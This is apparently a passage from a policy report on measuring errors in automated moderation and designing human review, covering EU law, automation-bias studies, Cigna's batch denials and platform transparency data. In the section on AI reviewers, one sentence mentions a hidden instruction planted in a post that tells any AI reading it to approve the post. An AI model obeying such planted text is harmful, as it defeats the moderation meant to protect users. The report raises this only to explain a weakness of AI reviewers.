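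A larger sample does not correct for reviewers' own mistakes. Suppose 1 percent of removals are wrong, and reviewers catch all of these but also misjudge 1.5 percent of the correct removals as errors. However many cases they check, they will report an error rate of about 2.5 percent, and more than half of the errors they report will be correct removals. Having two people judge each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements, reduces these mistakes and shows how common they are.

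People outside the platform can't check such a sample from the EU's database because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database doesn't hold the content that platforms restricted. One record, in the Commission's *Statement of reason details*, concerns a video posted on TikTok on 8 May 2026. According to the record, TikTok detected a breach of its misinformation policy by automated means, and the decision applies in 29 countries. A reader can't tell from this whether the video was a dangerous hoax or an obvious joke.

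A regulator could pick statements at random and require the platform to produce the content behind them. The platform would have to keep removed content long enough for the regulator to check it, and should not know in advance which cases the regulator will pick. A platform that chooses its own sample can leave out difficult cases, perhaps without meaning to, for example by dropping videos that take too long to watch.

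### When the sample finds nothing

Some mistakes matter far more than the average one. Software might remove a witness's footage of a police shooting, or suspend a shop's account in the week before Christmas. Suppose a reviewer checks 3,000 random removals for such severe errors and finds none.

Finding no severe errors in 3,000 cases rules out only rates above 0.1 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. If one removal in 1,000 were a severe error, the chance of finding none in 3,000 cases would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. The 105 million removals could therefore still include 105,000 severe errors, or about 570 a day.

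Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: if n random cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n. To lower that limit to one in a million, the reviewer would need to check 3 million cases and find no severe errors. At 30 seconds per case, this would take 19 people a year, and it still could not rule out 105 severe errors. An operator could therefore truthfully report that a review of a few thousand cases found no serious problems while its system causes hundreds a day.

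### Rare harms and small languages

It is usually better to sample separately from the cases where severe errors are likely. Suppose that 500,000 of the 105 million removals are news footage that the software misclassified as gratuitous violence. If 3,000 random cases from this group contain no severe errors, the group probably contains at most 500. If 3,000 random cases from all removals contained none, the limit would be 105,000. However, the limit of 500 covers only news footage, so the choice of group matters, and complaints are often a good guide to which group to choose.

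The same approach suits harmful content that the platform left up. If one in 100,000 of the videos left up is seriously harmful, a random sample of 22,500 will probably contain none. A reviewer would learn more by making each video's chance of selection proportional to its views, since a threat that two million people saw deserves more attention than one that nobody saw. She could also sample extra videos that scored just below the threshold for automatic removal.

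Small languages have a similar problem. Suppose that one in 1,000 removals is of Maltese content, and that the software gets 20 percent of these wrong and 2.4 percent of the rest. The overall error rate is then 2.42 percent, which a sample of 22,500 couldn't distinguish from 2.4 percent. The sample would contain about 22 Maltese cases with four or five errors among them, which might be enough to raise suspicion but not to estimate the Maltese error rate usefully. A sample of about 250 Maltese removals would measure that rate to within 5 percentage points.

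Reviewers also have to be able to read the posts they check. In the first half of 2024, TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish, according to Euronews, although it claimed to cover at least one official language of every EU member state. English is an official language in both Malta and Ireland, so the claim could be true without helping people who post in Maltese.

TikTok had several thousand moderators in total, but only six for Estonian and eight for Croatian, who also handled Serbian. If six people each review for six hours a day, 220 days a year, they provide 7,920 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so they couldn't keep even one person on duty around the clock.

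### Errors that come together

Reviewers can learn little from an average error rate about whether mistakes are scattered or all fall on the same people. Suppose a village floods, and for one afternoon the software treats every post with the village's name as spam, removing 5,000. A sample of 22,500 from the half-year's 105 million removals would contain about one of these posts, with a one in three chance of containing none. A reviewer who found one would record it as an ordinary mistake.

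When a moderation system keeps making the same mistake, counting removals is a better way to find it than sampling them. Software can count removals each hour by language, place and rule, and alert a person when a count jumps above its usual level. This requires no judgement about individual posts, but it works only for groupings the operator thought to track. If the mistaken removals continue for months, they also become part of the usual level and no longer trigger an alert.

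Some harms, such as a freelancer's gradual drop in search results, leave nothing to sample or count. Random checks of logged restrictions would miss them, however large the sample.

### Figures to ask for

Under the DSA, platforms' reports must already include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, and the largest platforms must also describe their moderators' language skills, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. An overseer needs more detail than a headline percentage provides:

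| Common headline figure | What to ask for as well |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of automated removals | The size of the random sample, who drew it, who judged the cases, and the margin of error |
| Number of removals | An estimate of the harmful content left up, weighted by views |
| Share of decisions without human review | How long people spent on the others |
| Number of moderators | Hours of review available in each language, and the number of cases waiting |
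| Average error rate | Separate rates for each language, type of content and severity of the penalty |
| No severe errors found | The highest rate that the sample could not rule out |

The operator should also report the number of errors alongside the accuracy rate. "97.6 percent correct" and "2.5 million wrong removals in six months" describe the same performance, but the second makes it much easier to judge whether the appeals department has enough staff.

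Measuring an error rate for rankings requires a definition of the correct order, and often nobody has set one. An overseer can instead compare how views, job offers or sales were distributed before and after each change to the software. If freelancers in one city lost half their views in the week of an update and freelancers elsewhere did not, the overseer knows where to start looking without inspecting any search results.

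## Designing human review and telling whether it works

Random sampling measures mistakes but corrects few of them, so lawmakers who want more of them corrected usually require human review. Three EU laws now do so, and they set different requirements for the reviewer.

### What EU law asks for

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An automatic loan refusal qualifies. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law or made with the person's explicit consent. An operator that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

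European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a company cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. Under the guidelines, the employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that people had played little more than a symbolic part in Uber's dismissal of several drivers.

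Another way to avoid Article 22 was to split a decision between two companies. The credit bureau SCHUFA argued that only the banks that bought its scores made decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument for cases where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court saw a gap in protection otherwise, because a bank cannot explain a score it didn't calculate, and the bureau would owe no explanation if it had officially decided nothing. So if banks refuse nearly everyone with a low score, Article 22 applies to the bureau, even though the banks issue the refusals.

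Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a "high-risk" system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. High-risk systems include software for credit scoring, recruitment, managing workers and deciding on welfare benefits, but not software that ranks social media feeds.

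The Platform Work Directive of 2024 is more specific, but it covers only people who work through apps. Only a human may suspend or fire them (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Software may still make many other decisions about them, but a worker can ask for a review and must get a written reply with reasons within two weeks. Platforms must work with workers' representatives at least every two years to evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers. The directive also protects staff who oversee the software from being fired or punished for overriding it, which would be a sensible rule for reviewers anywhere.

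### Which of these rules apply now

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force, according to the law firm Cooley. The regulation postponed the duties for the uses listed above to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, the duties apply from August 2028.

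All but four EU member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing the Platform Work Directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, EUobserver, 3 December). The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. A worker generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until her country has turned it into national law, so a courier in Berlin still depends mostly on the GDPR.

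Article 22 of the GDPR has not changed, although the European Commission proposed new wording in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The same reform would delete much of an older regulation on how platforms treat businesses, but a draft from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps, for now, the articles that the Platform Work Directive refers to.

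Article 22 already applies to some of the suspensions that the directive covers. The Dutch regulator fined Uber for breaching it and the duty to inform people about automated decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software suspended drivers when it flagged possible fraud or their ratings fell too low, and closed accounts whose ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped doing this and has appealed against the fine. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and some of the suspensions happened eight years before the regulator announced the fine.

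### Green's objection

All three laws assume that a person with enough authority and training will catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green questioned this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee public agencies' algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, others stressed that officials could override the software, and others demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these demands with the research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them.

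Green argues that policies requiring human oversight can do harm as well as fail to help. An agency may be more comfortable buying a flawed risk score if an official has the last word, and when the score harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in tests, and then to submit the evidence for public approval. Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check came fairly close to this, and the city abandoned the model.

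Much of the research Green relies on concerns people who see a score and then make a decision. Reopening a case with the file and the affected person's account is a different task, so his work doesn't show that review is useless. His demand for evidence is harder to answer, because few operators have published any tests of their reviewers.

### Reviewers who follow wrong advice

Newer experiments mostly support Green's pessimism. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations that imitated a racially biased model. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, people chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases.

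Professional experience may not help much. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar experiment on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system's advice as a fair system's.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors got correct advice throughout, while the rest got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9 percent and the second 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the correct advice helped both groups equally, the entire gap came from the three cases with errors, so the wrong advice lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The trial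 was small, but the effect was large given that the doctors' training had covered AI's mistakes.

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) helps explain why people don't simply learn to be more careful. The researchers gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and a chatbot they could consult, which was secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback after each answer did not remove the pattern.

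On those figures, consulting the chatbot is worthwhile as long as it is right more than 37.5 percent of the time. Most systems that need a reviewer are right far more often than that. A reviewer who defers to software that is right 97.6 percent of the time makes a sensible choice in each case, but she will still miss most of the errors she is there to find.

However, in three Dutch experiments published in 2023, one of them with civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. This is only mildly reassuring, because people may defer to any confident adviser. If they do, a second human reviewer who can see the first one's verdict will also tend to agree with it.

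### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The reviewers in these experiments looked at the cases, but in March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected claims without opening patients' files. Many US states expect a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software, PXDX, compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. Doctors then signed denials for the mismatches in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

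Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PXDX was simple sorting software without AI, that it applied to low-cost tests and procedures, and that the check took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. The last point is fair, although a patient whose claim is denied may have to pay the bill. Whether the software counts as AI hardly matters, because the dispute was about what the doctors did. If a decision depends only on whether a code appears on a list, 1.2 seconds may be enough time to review it, but then the doctor's signature adds nothing and the insurer should call the decision automated.

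Patients filed a class action in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of it to proceed. A California law in force since January 2025 bars insurers from leaving denials based on medical necessity to AI. It requires a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make them, but sets no minimum time for reviewing each claim.

### Which cases to review

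Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions and gets 2,400 of them wrong. Reviewers examine the 5 percent the software was least certain about. These 5,000 cases contain 1,200 errors, half the total, and 3,800 correct decisions. The reviewers fix 70 percent of the errors they see and wrongly overturn 5 percent of the correct decisions. They correct 840 errors and introduce 190 new ones, which leaves 1,750.

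The same reviewers would do worse with a different selection:

| Cases reviewed | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2,400 |
| The least certain 5% | 840 | 190 | 1,750 |
| A random 5% | 84 | 244 | 2,560 |
| All | 1,680 | 4,880 | 5,600 |

Reviewing everything more than doubles the number of errors. The reviewers are no less competent, but there are now 97,600 correct decisions for them to spoil. If e is the share of errors among the cases they see, f the share of those errors they fix and w the share of correct decisions they wrongly overturn, review reduces errors only when

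e × f > (1 − e) × w

If reviewers correct 70 percent of the wrong decisions they see (f) and wrongly change 5 percent of the correct ones (w), the error rate among reviewed cases (e) has to be above about 6.7 percent for review to remove more errors than it adds. The error rate is 24 percent among the least certain cases and 2.4 percent in a random sample. If the next 5 percent of cases contained 300 errors, an error rate of 6 percent, the operator should not send them for review because that rate is below the threshold.

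The result depends heavily on w, which operators rarely report. If reviewers wrongly overturned only 1 percent of correct decisions, reviewing everything would leave 1,696 errors, slightly fewer than reviewing the least certain cases did at 5 percent. An operator can lower w by having a second person confirm each reversal. If both people make mistakes independently, w falls from 5 percent to 0.25 percent and f from 70 to 49 percent. Even reviewing a random sample then corrects more errors than it introduces. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. An operator that thinks a wrongful suspension is ten times as harmful as a missed fraud should give it ten times the weight.

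Reviewing only uncertain cases misses the other 1,200 errors, in which the software was confident and wrong. The operator therefore also needs to review a random sample to measure how common these errors are, and to use complaints to find them. Reviewers of the random sample can record where they disagree with the software but leave each decision unchanged until a second person confirms the disagreement.

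### When to review and how

Human review before a decision takes effect can prevent harm, but it delays every other case. Delaying a million harmless posts to prevent one wrongful removal makes little sense, since a platform can restore a post. Lost income is harder to restore. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. According to Xinhua, Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch regulator, said a human should have reviewed Uber's suspensions first.

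A platform that doesn't want to leave a driver accused of assault on the road until Monday can have someone on duty at night to order a short suspension, then give the full case to a reviewer the next day. That costs money, but suspensions are rare enough for a large company to afford it.

The time each case needs depends on the evidence. An operator can have a few experienced people decide a hundred cases carefully, without a target, and record how long they take. If they average six minutes per case, a quota of 30 cases an hour gives reviewers only two minutes, a third of the time they need. At six minutes each, the 5,000 cases in the example would take 500 hours, or about 83 six-hour days for one reviewer.

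Reviewers also do better if they form a view before they see the software's advice. In an experiment with 199 people, published in 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that designs making people decide first, or wait for the advice, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People liked those designs least, so an operator that judges designs by reviewers' satisfaction will probably drop them.

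Reviewers may need some practice without the software to stay competent. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, doctors at four Polish clinics who performed colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced an AI tool and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could account for some of the drop.

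Formal authority to overturn a decision does little good if using it is unpleasant, for instance because a manager counts reversals as delays. The operator can ask reviewers for a one-sentence reason for every decision or for none, rather than only when they disagree with the software. The operator also has to give reviewers the evidence, because someone who sees "fraud risk: 0.91" but no trips, messages or receipts can only guess whether the software is right.

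### Planted test cases

Airport security tests its screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, then shows the screeners whether they spotted the weapons. An operator can similarly test reviewers by mixing cases with known answers into their queues, as long as the results never reach a real person's account.

Planted errors measure f and keep reviewers alert. In a visual search experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who sees one error a week will probably miss a larger share of errors than a reviewer who sees several a day.

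The operator also has to plant correct decisions to measure w. Otherwise a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score. Fifty planted errors can measure a catch rate of 70 percent to within about 13 percentage points, which is precise enough to spot a failing reviewer but not to rank good ones. At two a day, planting fifty takes five working weeks. The planted cases should resemble the software's real errors, and ideally be errors found in earlier random samples, because reviewers soon recognise artificial ones.

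### AI reviewers

A second AI model could read all 100,000 decisions, including those the first system was confident about. If it flagged 70 percent of the errors and 5 percent of the correct decisions, and human reviewers examined everything it flagged, they would see 6,560 cases, of which 1,680 were errors. At their usual rates, they would fix 1,176 errors and introduce 244 new ones, leaving 1,468 in total. That is fewer than the 1,750 left by reviewing the least certain cases, but it takes about a third more human work.

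This assumes that the second model is as likely to catch one error as another. Suppose instead that half of the errors come from something both systems misclassify, such as a dialect word that looks like a slur, and that the second model flags none of these. The reviewers then fix only 588 errors and still add 244, so 2,056 remain. The operator would have done better with the simple uncertainty rule. It might not notice, because the two systems would agree on nearly every decision, and the operator could mistake that agreement for evidence that the decisions were right.

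Language models, which learn from similar data, often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would produce agreement a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so buying the reviewing model from another supplier only partly solves the problem. Both systems may also be vulnerable to the same trick, such as a hidden instruction in a post that tells any AI reading it to approve the post.

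Giving the second system different evidence should help more. If the first one suspends a driver because of his ratings, the second could look at his trip records and messages. The operator should then test the second system on errors that the first one made. The 540 or so errors in the earlier sample of 22,500 removals would be enough to estimate the second system's catch rate to within about 4 percentage points. A high score on a general benchmark can't replace this test, because the benchmark's questions may be unrelated to the first system's weaknesses.

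An AI reviewer does not satisfy a legal requirement for human review, but it can help check the human reviewers' work, for instance by finding nearly identical cases that two reviewers decided differently.

### Signs of nominal review

The most commonly cited sign that human review isn't working is a low rate of reversals. In Poland, clerks could change the category that software assigned to an unemployed person, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. This figure alone doesn't show whether the clerks checked carefully, because careful clerks would also change very little if the software were nearly always right. To interpret the rate, the overseer needs to know how many errors the reviewers faced. If the reviewers in the example overturned 0.5 percent of the least certain cases, or 25 decisions, they would have caught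 at most 25 of 1,200 errors.

Most of the other signs can have innocent explanations too:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviewers finish before they could have opened the file | The case turns on one fact that is already on the screen |
| They sign decisions in batches | The cases are identical, such as 500 listings of one recalled toy |
| Their targets reward only speed | Planted cases show that they stay accurate at that speed |
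| Their corrections never lead to a change in the software | The errors have nothing in common |
| They see the software's score but not the evidence | None |
| They have to explain reversals but not approvals | None |

Operators already hold most of the information needed to check these signs. Case-management software usually records when a reviewer opens and closes a file, so a regulator can ask for the distribution of review times as well as the average. An average of four minutes could mean that a reviewer spends 40 minutes on one case in ten and none on the rest.

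### Keeping a person when accuracy does not improve

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did somewhat worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to do better where people alone outperformed the AI. Reviewers are most likely to have that advantage when they know something the software doesn't, such as that a driver's rating fell because passengers had confused him with someone else. Reviewers won't learn this by rereading the software's data, so someone has to ask the driver.

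Some legal scholars defend human judgement on other grounds. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy, those who judge others should be liable to the same kind of judgement. A judge could one day stand trial and a caseworker could lose her job and need benefits, but software can't end up in either position. Aziz Huq replied to arguments of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision, since human judgement is often biased and opaque too, and would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

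Huq's argument is persuasive for routine decisions. If a marketplace removed a listing as a duplicate, few sellers would feel wronged because no human had looked at it, and most would prefer the faster and more accurate answer. The case for human review is stronger when the decision could take away someone's home or livelihood, or when applying the rule correctly would still be cruel. A welfare officer can notice that a claimant missed a deadline because her son had died that week, and can waive the penalty. A test that treats every departure from the rule as an error would count this waiver against the officer.

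A human reviewer can also refuse to continue. If an agency's software begins cutting off hundreds of families, a caseworker who must sign each letter may object or tell a journalist. This protection depends on her reading each letter, so it is lost if she signs them fifty at a time.

These benefits can justify some loss of accuracy, but the operator should measure the loss. If holding a hearing before every eviction notice led to 30 more wrong decisions per 10,000, tenants might well still want the hearings, but they could reasonably change their minds if it led to 900 more.

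## Reading public records and getting research data

Operators hold most of the evidence about their own reviewers, so outsiders usually have to start with what the law makes public. In the EU, the easiest source is the database of statements of reasons, which anyone can search without permission.

### What a statement of reasons contains

A statement has 35 fields, according to *Record Sufficiency* (2026). They record what the platform did (such as removing a video or suspending an account), whether it relied on a law or on its own terms, the type of content, the countries affected, the dates, what prompted the decision, and how far software was involved. No field records the content itself, the user, the number of people who had already seen the post, or whether the platform later reversed the decision.

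*Record Sufficiency* also checked 25 real statements, each from a different platform, against ten questions about what a decision record should preserve. All of them identified the platform and recorded whether the decision was automated. Only five recorded that the platform did not also consider the content illegal. This matters for measuring how much illegal material a platform removes, because content that breaks the law usually also breaks the platform's terms. LinkedIn and Pinterest file such cases under their terms. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Snapchat was the only one of the eight largest social platforms to mark them systematically, in 28.9 percent of its cases.

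Platforms also seldom fill in the optional fields that would explain a decision in more detail. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) tries to compensate by using language models to match the database's categories to the platforms' published terms. This is a sensible workaround, but outsiders still have to guess at something the platform already knows.

Very large platforms also publish transparency reports every six months, with totals for the same decisions. The reports for the second half of 2025 were the first to use a common EU template, so a program could compare them with the database. Trujillo and colleagues made this comparison for the eight largest social platforms.

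### Late statements

Platforms must file statements "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat filed theirs on the day of the decision, and YouTube generally took one day. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, and it filed nothing on 36 days of the half-year. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days and then worked through the backlog, with a median delay of 30.9 days.

A researcher who looked up X's decisions two weeks after an election would therefore have found few of them, and might have wrongly concluded that X had made few. Anyone using the database to study recent events should check how far behind each platform is in reporting its decisions.

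### Checking one figure against another

Platforms impose most restrictions on their own initiative, not in response to a complaint, and cite their own terms. The database and the reports should show the same number of these restrictions. The table shows both counts, in millions, and the overall quality scores that Trujillo and colleagues gave each source, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).

| Platform | Actions in database | Actions in report | Database score | Report score |
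|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 | 4.29 | 4.67 |
| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 | 4.29 | 4.67 |
| Pinterest | 168.6 | 184.3 | 3.43 | 4.17 |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 | 3.57 | 4.00 |
| YouTube (actions exclude ads) | 0.17 | 30.0 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.8 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.0 | 4.29 | 3.67 |
| X | none | 20.9 | 1.00 | 4.67 |

To repeat the check for TikTok, a reader selects its statements for the half-year, keeps those that TikTok marked as its own initiative and as breaches of its terms, and counts them. The result is 89.5 million short of the report. (TikTok's 112 million removals in the same period are a smaller number again, presumably because a platform can also restrict a video without removing it.)

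Late filing explains little of the gap of 89.5 million. If every statement arrived 17.6 days late, a count by filing date would miss about 25 million decisions from December but pick up a similar number from June. If TikTok never filed anything for the decisions it made on the 36 silent days, that would account for about 51 million. The rest could come from a difference in what the two sources count as one action. The gap therefore doesn't prove that TikTok hid anything, but it is specific enough for a regulator to ask TikTok about, and finding it took only public data.

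The gap in X's filings has a larger effect, because X files statements only about illegal content and leaves out everything it restricts under its own terms. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* cites an earlier finding that TikTok takes nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X. In the database for late 2025, the ratio is still about 280. In the totals from the two companies' reports, TikTok's rate is about four and a half times X's, so most of the difference in the database comes from what the companies file.

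The statements that X does file are odd too. Nearly all of the roughly 218,000 concern "synthetic media", and nearly all say that X made the decision without any automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. There is a similar contradiction at a much larger scale at Meta, whose reports describe extensive automated moderation on Facebook and Instagram but which classified no statements as fully automated. If Meta still files this way, the database's headline share of fully automated decisions is too low.

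The scores in the table summarize these mismatches poorly. LinkedIn gets 4.29 for a database record that omits 96 percent of the actions in its own report, and YouTube gets 4.00 for one that omits more than 99 percent. Trujillo and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. A reader with a particular question will learn more from the mismatch in the figure she needs.

### Other checks that need no permission

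*From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram's reporting, proposes checking whether a report is consistent with itself, with earlier reports and with a second source. Pinterest's filings show why comparing reports over time is useful. The company filed about one statement for every two users in the database's early data and about two for every user in late 2025, so either it began to moderate far more or it began to count differently.

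It also helps to check a report's figures against outside data. YouTube reported 47 million monthly signed-in users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google attributes this to limits on tracking people across devices, but the figure fails the company's own test that users should not generally outnumber residents and businesses combined.

Readers have reason to be equally suspicious of the reports' accuracy figures. YouTube reported that its software had a recall of 0.15 percent for users' content and 99.96 percent for advertisements. Taken literally, the first figure means the software misses almost everything, so YouTube probably used some other definition. TikTok reported a recall of 93.8 percent and also said that software made 93.8 percent of its removals in the same half-year. That may be a coincidence, but if TikTok entered the automated share as its recall, the figure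 doesn't measure how many harmful videos it left up.

Under the template, platforms should report these figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, while X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country, so readers can't easily tell how the software handles, for example, Russian in Estonia.

### What platforms say about their rankings

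Restrictions leave a record, though a poor one, but for rankings the public mostly has only a paragraph in the terms of service. Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. It doesn't require numbers, whereas US rules required Sabre's owner to disclose the weight of each criterion.

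TikTok's help page on how it recommends content is typical. It lists three groups of factors: what the user does, such as liking, sharing, skipping or finishing a video; information about the video, such as its sounds, hashtags and country; and information about the user, such as language, location and type of device. According to the page, most users' own behaviour generally counts for more than the other factors.

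A reader can predict from this that if she watches baking videos to the end, she should get more of them. She can also predict that the feeds of two new accounts should diverge faster if the accounts differ only in which videos are watched than if they differ only in the type of phone. An experiment could test this second prediction and prove it wrong.

A viewer can't predict from the page which of two baking videos she will see first. It doesn't explain whether a like makes up for skipping after three seconds, or whether an angry comment counts as interest. Its phrase "counts for more" would be true whether behaviour supplied 51 percent of the score or 99 percent. A baker who posts on TikTok learns even less, because nothing in the text would help her work out why last week's video reached a tenth of her usual audience.

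X published its ranking weights, which shows that platforms could disclose much more. A good test of any Article 27 text is to try to use it to write a forecast that could turn out false. If nobody can, the text may meet the legal requirement, but it is of no use to an overseer.

### China's algorithm filings

Since March 2022, China has required companies to file recommendation algorithms with the state. The requirement covers services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, and the first public list, in August 2022, included the food-delivery company Meituan. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2022) traces how delivery riders, investigative journalists and academics shaped one section of the rules. In 2020 a widely read magazine investigation had described riders running red lights to meet delivery times that the software kept shortening.

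A company files the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to disclose, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners' *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions*. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then has 30 working days to issue a filing number or refuse and give reasons. The company must report any change to the filed information within ten working days.

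The company writes a short public description of the algorithm's principles and purpose, while the self-assessment stays with the regulator. Because the update deadline applies to the filed information, a company can presumably change a weight every day without updating a description that never mentioned it. A delivery rider can learn from the register that Meituan has dispatch software, but not how many minutes the software allows for a trip across town in the rain.

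The register is also incomplete by design, as a bank's credit score or a hospital's list of priority patients would normally fall outside it.

More recent Chinese rules address delivery times and pay directly. In January 2026 the regulator issued a trial "negative list" of practices that delivery, ride-hailing and other platforms should avoid, aimed at problems such as discriminatory order allocation and excessive delivery penalties, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). In April the Communist Party and the government issued guidelines urging platforms to let workers know and help set the algorithm's rules, to consult trade unions on pay and estimated task times, and to undergo regular audits, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 27)* (2026). In May Meituan announced 13 measures, including more transparency about dispatch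 and changes to its rules on overtime and order allocation, as TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026) reports.

On paper, this gives riders more than EU law gives a freelancer who drops in search results. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it works, because the progress reports come from the regulator and the companies, and China's only legal trade unions answer to the Party. China's rules on algorithmic pricing, which took effect on 10 April 2026, have the same weakness as Article 27. One commentator warned in Jiemian News' *China moves to rein in algorithmic pricing with new platform rules* that platforms could comply with the disclosure rules without revealing what materially affects prices.

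### The Dutch register

The Dutch Algorithm Register, where Amsterdam listed Smart Check, covers public bodies instead of companies. An entry typically gives the system's purpose, its legal basis, the data it uses, people's role in decisions and the risks the agency considered. Anyone can read the whole entry, which is more useful than a filing number to a citizen who wants to know whether software was involved in her benefits letter.

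But agencies decide what to list. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only 5 percent of them in the register. Not all of the 433 were in use, so the true gap was smaller than that figure suggests. Still, a reader who finds no entry for an agency can't conclude that it has no algorithm. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, which would eventually make registration mandatory for some of the same systems.

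The register also describes how an agency meant a system to work, and it has no standard field for error rates in live use. A description of Smart Check's design would have reassured most readers, but the model failed in live use. An agency that already measures these error rates could add them to its entry with little extra work.

### Public data for researchers

None of these records contains an actual post or a user's feed. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers who study systemic risks two ways to get such data from very large platforms. They apply to the platform for public data, such as posts that anyone can see, and to a national regulator for data that the platform keeps internally.

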